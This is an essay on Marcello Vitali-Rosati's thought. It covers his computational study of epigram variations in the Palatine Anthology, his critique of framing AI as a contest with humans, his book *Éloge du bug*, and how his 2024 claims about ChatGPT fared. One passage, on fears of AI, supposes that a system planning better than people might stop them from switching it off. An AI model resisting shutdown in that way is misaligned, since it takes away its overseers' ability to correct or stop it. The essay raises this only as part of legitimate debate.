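The research concerns the Palatine Anthology, a collection of about 4,000 epigrams that took shape in tenth-century Byzantium. It contains work by more than a hundred poets, the earliest from the sixth century BC. An epigram was originally a short poem for inscription on a tomb, a wall or an object. Once it had become a literary genre, poets rewrote their predecessors' epigrams to show off their own skill. Scholars call these rewritings variations, and the classicist Sonya Tarán counted 120 groups of them.

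In epigram 13 of Book 6, Leonidas of Tarentum has three brothers dedicate their nets to the god Pan. Pigres hunts birds, Damis hunts four-footed animals and Cleitor catches fish, and Leonidas asks Pan to send each of them a good catch. Epigram 6.11, from the Roman period, has the same brothers and god but describes the nets in new words. Cleitor, for instance, now rows at night and has a net for red mullet. Some eight centuries after Leonidas, Julian of Egypt retold the story in four lines in 6.12.

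Epigram 6.17 is a parody by an unknown author whom scholars call Pseudo-Lucian. Three courtesans offer toys to Aphrodite, each from the earnings of her own speciality, and the speaker asks the goddess to send each the appropriate profits.

These poems clearly belong together, but it is hard to say why. The parody drops the brothers, the nets and Pan, but its Greek wording follows Leonidas more closely than 6.11 does. In his opening line the three brothers dedicate these nets, and in the parody the three courtesans dedicate these toys, with the same verb in the same place. A definition based on shared characters and subject would include 6.11 and 6.12 but exclude the parody. A definition based on shared sentence structure would include the parody and probably exclude 6.11. The scholar Pierre Laurens distinguishes rhetorical, stylistic and paradigmatic variations, and Vitali-Rosati expects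 to need at least one definition for each type.

### How the team tests a definition

One could instead let a program search for variations and ask a specialist in Greek how many it got right. Researchers have already searched Greek literature with Word Mover's Distance, which represents words as points in space and measures how far the words of one text are from those of another. Vitali-Rosati thinks that having a specialist score the program turns research into another contest, in which the machine counts as intelligent if it agrees with the human. The specialist may never have defined "variation", so nobody knows exactly what the score measures.

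His own team marks the epigrams it considers variations and sorts them by type. The team also defines each type and turns the definition into an algorithm. They count a definition as good if its algorithm finds the variations they have marked. He describes the work as intra-action because their reading of the poems affects the program and the program's results affect their reading. The Canada Research Chair on Digital Textualities' *IAL Workshop with Marianne Reboul* (2025) gives the aim as refining the definitions that philologists use. The team is not trying to discover new variations.

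Human labels still decide whether the algorithm passes this test. The project's page, *literary ai*, promises an algorithm that will identify "without fail" all the variations that people have already identified, and will thereby "understand" the concept. The method differs from the contest mainly in that Vitali-Rosati's team counts a mistake against the definition rather than the machine, so they have to work out which features they were relying on when they called two poems variations. *Verse, Variation, and Meaning* (2026), a study of Byzantine book epigrams, relies on human judgement more openly, using people's comparisons of verses as a benchmark for computer models.

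Finding every marked variation is also too weak a test. An algorithm could pass it by classifying every pair of epigrams as a variation, which for 4,000 epigrams means almost 8 million pairs. The algorithm must also reject the pairs that are not variations, and Vitali-Rosati asks for criteria that identify both kinds of pair.

A definition can also agree with the labels without being clear. At the January 2025 workshop, the team tried out a version of the language model BERT for ancient Greek. If such a model found every variation and nothing else, the definition would consist of millions of numerical weights, formal and unambiguous but unreadable to any philologist. ChatGPT raises the same difficulty, since Vitali-Rosati offers only a "more or less" accurate summary of the definition of intelligence he finds in it.

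The program's results can change what the team regards as a variation, so the team might also reach agreement by adjusting the labels to suit the program. They could guard against this by labelling part of the Anthology in advance and setting it aside until the definition is finished.

*Le projet Intelligence artificielle littéraire (IAL)* (Audin, Verstraete et al., 2024) describes the project's first experiments, which used a French translation of Book 6. The abstract gives no success rate. Translation can hide the similarities the project is looking for. In the French versions that Vitali-Rosati prints, for example, the brothers "ont consacré" (have dedicated) their nets and the courtesans "offrent" (offer) their toys, although the Greek uses the same verb in both cases.

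At the 2025 workshop, the team was still discussing how to treat an epigram when only part of it is a variation, how a variation differs from a theme that many poets share, and how similar two epigrams must be for one to count as a variation of the other. Scholars could have asked these questions without a computer, but it is hard to write the algorithm without answering them.

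## Enthusiasm, fear and the material conditions of knowledge

In his research on epigrams, Vitali-Rosati tries to avoid scoring a machine against a human. In the April 2024 article, he writes that the central question in public debate about AI always seems to be "who is better, the human or the machine?"

### Wonder and contempt

When humans seem better than machines, people conclude that developers must improve the machines until they catch up. People panic when machines seem better, and look for something else to count as human so that they can feel superior again. Enthusiastic and fearful people disagree about which is ahead, but both assume that humans and machines are competing.

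One person can have both reactions. The abstract of Vitali-Rosati's talk in the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *AI Webinar with Marcello Vitali-Rosati* (2025) describes "immense astonishment" at a chatbot that answers questions, alongside "a form of disdain" for what the machine supposedly will never do.

In *Scientific rationality, human fuzziness, and trendy corporate logic*, a blog post written for a Montréal workshop, Vitali-Rosati (2024) asks why a chatbot excites people while a program that calculates the exact time of the next solar eclipse leaves them indifferent. Part of his answer is that any child can talk, but nobody can say precisely how, so programmers found speech very hard to model. Adding numbers is easy to program because it requires explicit knowledge of the rules. People are therefore most impressed when a machine does something they find effortless.

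In the same post he objects to the name "generative AI" because it implies that older programs could not produce anything new. A calculator given 1 + 1 outputs 2, which was not in the input. But the rules of addition already determine that answer, and people who ask whether machines can create usually mean something less predictable.

He returned to the subject in a June 2025 lecture at the Digital Humanities Summer Institute (DHSI). According to DHSI's *2025 Institute Lectures*, he proposed to define creativity formally instead of asking whether machines have it, and to start from the "temperature" of language models. A language model gives every possible next word a score, *z*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, after dividing each score by the temperature *T*:

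*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / [exp(*z*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*z*ₙ/*T*)]

If only three words are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the program picks the lowest-scoring word about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, about 9% at 1 and about 19% at 2. A higher temperature therefore produces more surprising text.

This definition of creativity is clear and easy to test, but it covers only departures from the expected. At a very high temperature, the program writes gibberish, which is surprising but seldom creative. A fuller definition would need criteria for which departures are worth making.

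### Whether there has been a revolution

Vitali-Rosati distrusts anyone who calls recent AI a revolution. He points out that Hofstadter's 1979 book already contains the discussions people have today. Neural networks that work with probabilities have existed since at least the 1960s, and some of the mathematics is much older. At the start of the nineteenth century, Carl Friedrich Gauss used linear regression, which fits a line to observations while keeping the errors small. Training a neural network also means adjusting numbers, sometimes billions of them, to reduce errors.

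Vitali-Rosati grants that transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, are recent and that computers have become vastly more powerful. He says these changes are real, but that people can understand them only as part of a continuous history.

That history rebuts the idea that AI began in 2022, but old components can still combine into something new. Printing with movable type combined paper, presses and metal casting, which all existed already, and it changed how Europeans read and argued. A philosopher who believes that tools shape thought has particular reason to care when a tool becomes far more powerful, even if the mathematics behind it is old.

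### The intelligence that ChatGPT rewards

Vitali-Rosati finds in ChatGPT a definition of intelligence that combines word prediction, weighted by attention, with the expectations of a Western public. In his blog post, he illustrates prediction with the phrase "Eiffel Tower is in", which a model might continue with "Paris" (50% probability), "France" (40%) or "Europe" (7%).

The public's expectations influence a later stage of training. A model that has only learned to continue text is capable but often does not do what its users want, so developers train it further to give answers that people approve of. Vitali-Rosati says this smooths the program's output into politically acceptable statements. Good manners thus become part of the definition of intelligence, and a company decides whose standards of manners apply.

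Vitali-Rosati compares ChatGPT's output to bar-room talk, because ChatGPT can produce clear, plausible text on any subject without checking it. He thinks contemporary society values this ability highly, but he finds little scientific intelligence in it. In the November post, he blames a capitalist preference for fast results for leading researchers to use ChatGPT to save time and add lines to their CVs.

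Vitali-Rosati even reads Turing's 1950 paper as a joke at human expense. Turing's machine has to hide how fast it can calculate, or the judge will recognise it. Vitali-Rosati thinks the point is that a machine can easily match people if they value small talk most. In April he had presented the test as Turing's serious way to avoid a concept nobody could define.

### The functional imperative and the bug

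*Éloge du bug*, published three weeks after the April article, is about what people demand of technology. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller legrandj.eu, calls this demand the functional imperative, the idea that technology should simply work and nobody should need to ask questions. The same description, part of which the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities quotes in English, says that people have largely delegated political, ethical, cultural and social choices to private companies, which quickly offered "functional solutions" for almost everything.

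*Elogio del bug*, a Spanish-language review by Debouy (2024), goes through the book chapter by chapter. The book's first sentence is "I don't have a smartphone", and each chapter starts from a story. Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, whose hero wakes up as an insect and cannot go to work, introduces the demand for efficiency. Vitali-Rosati's examples include Word, Zoom and the management of work and health data. He regrets that, for efficiency, people gave up things such as intellectual freedom and the right of access to data. A university that adopts Zoom for its seminars, for instance, gets a convenient service but lets a company decide what a host can do to the other participants.

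The next chapter compares users to Aladdin. They enjoy a lamp that grants their wishes but don't ask what view of the world its makers built into it. Vitali-Rosati thinks freedom requires "digital literacy", by which he means the ability to understand and choose one's digital environment and to think critically about what one needs from it.

He also attacks what he calls the rhetoric of immateriality. The word "cloud", for example, makes it easy to forget that a document sits on a disk in a building that somebody owns. According to Debouy, Vitali-Rosati traces this neglect to a contempt for matter that goes back to Plato and resembles the contempt he met among colleagues who thought file formats beneath them.

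When a tool breaks or becomes awkward to use, the bug interrupts people and makes them pay attention to the tool. Vitali-Rosati compares this effect to the *daimon*, the inner voice that held Socrates back from doing things.

His best example is a browser that displays "Ã©dition" instead of "édition". Early American computers used ASCII, which numbers 128 characters but doesn't include é. Later systems added accented letters in incompatible ways. UTF-8, now the usual system on the web, stores é as two numbers, 195 and 169. The older Latin-1 system uses a single number for each character, with 195 for Ã and 169 for ©. A browser that reads a UTF-8 page as Latin-1 therefore shows é as Ã©. The other letters display correctly because both systems kept ASCII's numbers for unaccented letters.

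The error supports Vitali-Rosati's point that English dominates digital environments. French writers encounter a history of character codes that people writing in English may never learn about.

Most bugs teach people much less. A busy editor will replace "Ã©" with "é" throughout the file and move on, and a patient whose hospital loses her records learns nothing that makes up for the loss. Bugs are a good occasion for curiosity only when users have the time and means to examine how the system works.

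Chatbot errors are harder to notice and trace. A reader can see that "Ã©dition" is garbled, but a made-up title in a list of Proust's novels looks just like a real one. Even a user who notices the made-up title usually cannot inspect the program that produced it, because chatbot applications are, in Vitali-Rosati's description, proprietary and opaque.

### Choosing what to depend on

Debouy does not discuss AI in her review, but the book's argument extends to it. If people think partly through their tools, whoever chooses those tools also decides part of how people think. Letting a company choose them would matter little if the tools only delivered finished thoughts. The political argument of *Éloge du bug* requires only that thought depend on tools, not that file formats think or that rocks have access to the Cretaceous.

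Vitali-Rosati's remedy is to choose technology more deliberately. Someone who installs Linux, a free operating system, has to pick a "distribution", a version that a group has packaged with other programs and its own update policy, while someone who buys a laptop with Windows preinstalled doesn't face that choice. In the last chapter, he contrasts Henry Ford, who thought people became free by relying on machines, with Epicurus, who taught in a garden. He recommends tending a shared "digital garden" of devices, connections and platforms that suit its users' needs and views of the world, much as people arrange their homes.

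His account of freedom stresses independence, but this is mostly compatible with his rejection of the humanist fantasy of a self that depends on nothing. According to Debouy, he wants people to rely as little as possible on the technologies of large corporations. They can still rely on other things, as a gardener relies on tools and neighbours.

He doesn't expect everyone to switch to one virtuous system either. *Interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on Usbek&Rica* (Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, 2024) quotes him as saying that the idea is "not to have one digital world, but to have several".

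Debouy calls the book provocative and stimulating, and complains only about its gender-inclusive French spelling. She does not raise the practical objection that nobody has time to understand every tool they use. A nurse coming home from a night shift may reasonably want a phone that just works. Vitali-Rosati's argument is more convincing for institutions such as universities, which choose tools for thousands of people and can pay someone to examine them.

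### His verdicts on ChatGPT, two years later

In April 2024, Vitali-Rosati wrote that ChatGPT could not apply formal rules or query structured data. He added that generative methods have stunning applications but do not advance knowledge.

The first verdict was already doubtful when he published it, because paying users could have ChatGPT write and run Python programs that apply formal rules and search databases. He could answer that the Python software did this while the language model only wrote text, but turning a question into the right query is also an ability, and he gave ChatGPT no credit for it.

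On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture concerns problems that are hard to solve exactly. Suppose a city wants to post as few guards as possible at street corners so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. Finding the smallest number is very hard, but a simple method never uses more than twice as many. The proof implies that improving on this guarantee by any fixed margin is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

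OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step against formal rules. Producing such a proof requires following formal rules through a very long argument, which Vitali-Rosati thought ChatGPT could not do. The proof also settled a question that specialists had failed to settle for years, so his claim that generative methods do not advance knowledge is false.

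The proof also undermines Vitali-Rosati's stricter argument in the November post, that studying language models can be scientific but using them cannot, however good the results. His reasons are that the models' behaviour is partly random, that companies hide how the applications work, and that people use the same application for every purpose instead of building a method for the task.

None of this matters much for a proof that Lean has checked. Mathematicians have always got ideas from hunches and lucky guesses, but a proof's validity depends on its steps, and anyone can run the checker again and get the same answer. The ban on randomness is also too strict outside mathematics. Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random, and repeating one would give slightly different figures.

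Vitali-Rosati was thinking mainly of the humanities, where his warning is more convincing. He had heard colleagues say that ChatGPT "works well" for transcribing manuscripts or for marking up texts in TEI, a standard way of labelling names, verses and other parts of a document. Software can check that the labels are in the right format, but it can't confirm that "Paris" is the Trojan prince and not the city. Scholars who use ChatGPT for this can still work scientifically if they check a sample and report the errors, but otherwise they have only an impression that it works.

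He also has a point about understanding when he quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, for whom science is what people understand well enough to teach to a computer. A Lean proof makes every step explicit enough for a computer, but in this case people did not teach the computer those steps. They can therefore know that the conjecture is true without understanding why. But they can also study the proof, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that it introduces a completely new construction, so specialists have something to understand as well as a result.

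Later events have given more support to Vitali-Rosati's warning against mistaking the limits of one model for limits of machines in general. But he ignored this warning when he judged generative methods as a whole by the chatbots of 2024, much as Turing's sceptics generalised from the machines they had seen.

### Fears that do not depend on superiority

People can fear AI without believing that humans are superior. A patient may worry that a program will miscalculate her dose, and a voter may worry about forged videos, without either caring whether humans or machines are more intelligent. The fear of losing control of AI does involve a comparison, because a system that plans better than people might stop them from switching it off. But the comparison is about power rather than worth, so someone who thought the machine better in every respect could still object to being under its control.

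Vitali-Rosati's best reply comes from a lecture of 22 November 2024, "Intelligence is inevitably artificial: misplaced fears and ignored dangers". In the abstract, published by the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, he says the real stakes lie in the "political, economic and cultural arrangements" that determine how industry develops computational methods. He wants people to look for the danger of AI in how companies and governments build and use it.

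This works well for accidents and misuse. After a wrong dose, asking who bought the program and who tested it is more useful than asking whether doctors are cleverer than software. He can also ask whose control people are afraid of losing, since most of them never had any say in what technology companies do. He has kept to this theme. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities lists a talk of 19 November 2026 titled "Who decides who is human? Authority at the time of big tech".

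Vitali-Rosati's diagnosis fits the fear of being outdone much better than the fear of a system that nobody can stop. Neither the owners nor the users of such a system could control it, and changing who owns it would not restore control. Political and economic arrangements help determine whether anyone builds it and how carefully they test it first, but people would still need to know what it can do and how to restrain it.

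### Bonanni's objection

Nicolas Bonanni (2025) objects to calling machines intelligent, arguing that doing so reduces intelligence to calculation and serves capitalism. He is responding to Franck Cochoy, who credits AI systems with an intelligence of the same nature as ours.

Part of this objection does not apply to Vitali-Rosati. He rejects the expression "artificial intelligence", asks people to stop trying to make machines intelligent, and complains about capitalism himself. He praises his research on epigrams for wasting time instead of saving it.

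The charge that Vitali-Rosati reduces intelligence to calculation is more plausible, because he accepts only formal definitions as good and wants ones that an algorithm can implement. He can reply that each definition covers a single ability and that none is final. Someone who defines one type of literary variation, for example, has not claimed that reading poetry is nothing but calculation.

But in the November post he goes further, dividing human activity into "scientific rationality" and "fuzziness" and saying that the rational part is what he finds "really intelligent about us". Most of what people do, including talking, falls under fuzziness. This resembles the old definition of man as the rational animal, which he criticises elsewhere as a way of ranking humans above others. He no longer uses reason to rank humans above machines, but he still uses it to rank some human abilities above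 others, and he prefers the ones that people can most easily turn into programs.

Formal definitions can also serve capitalism whatever their authors intend. By Knuth's standard, defining an ability precisely means learning to automate it, and a company can then sell the result. Vitali-Rosati's example of attention shows how close formal definition and commercial use can be. He values attention as a formal account of how meaning arises, but notes that researchers at Google developed it to make computation more efficient.
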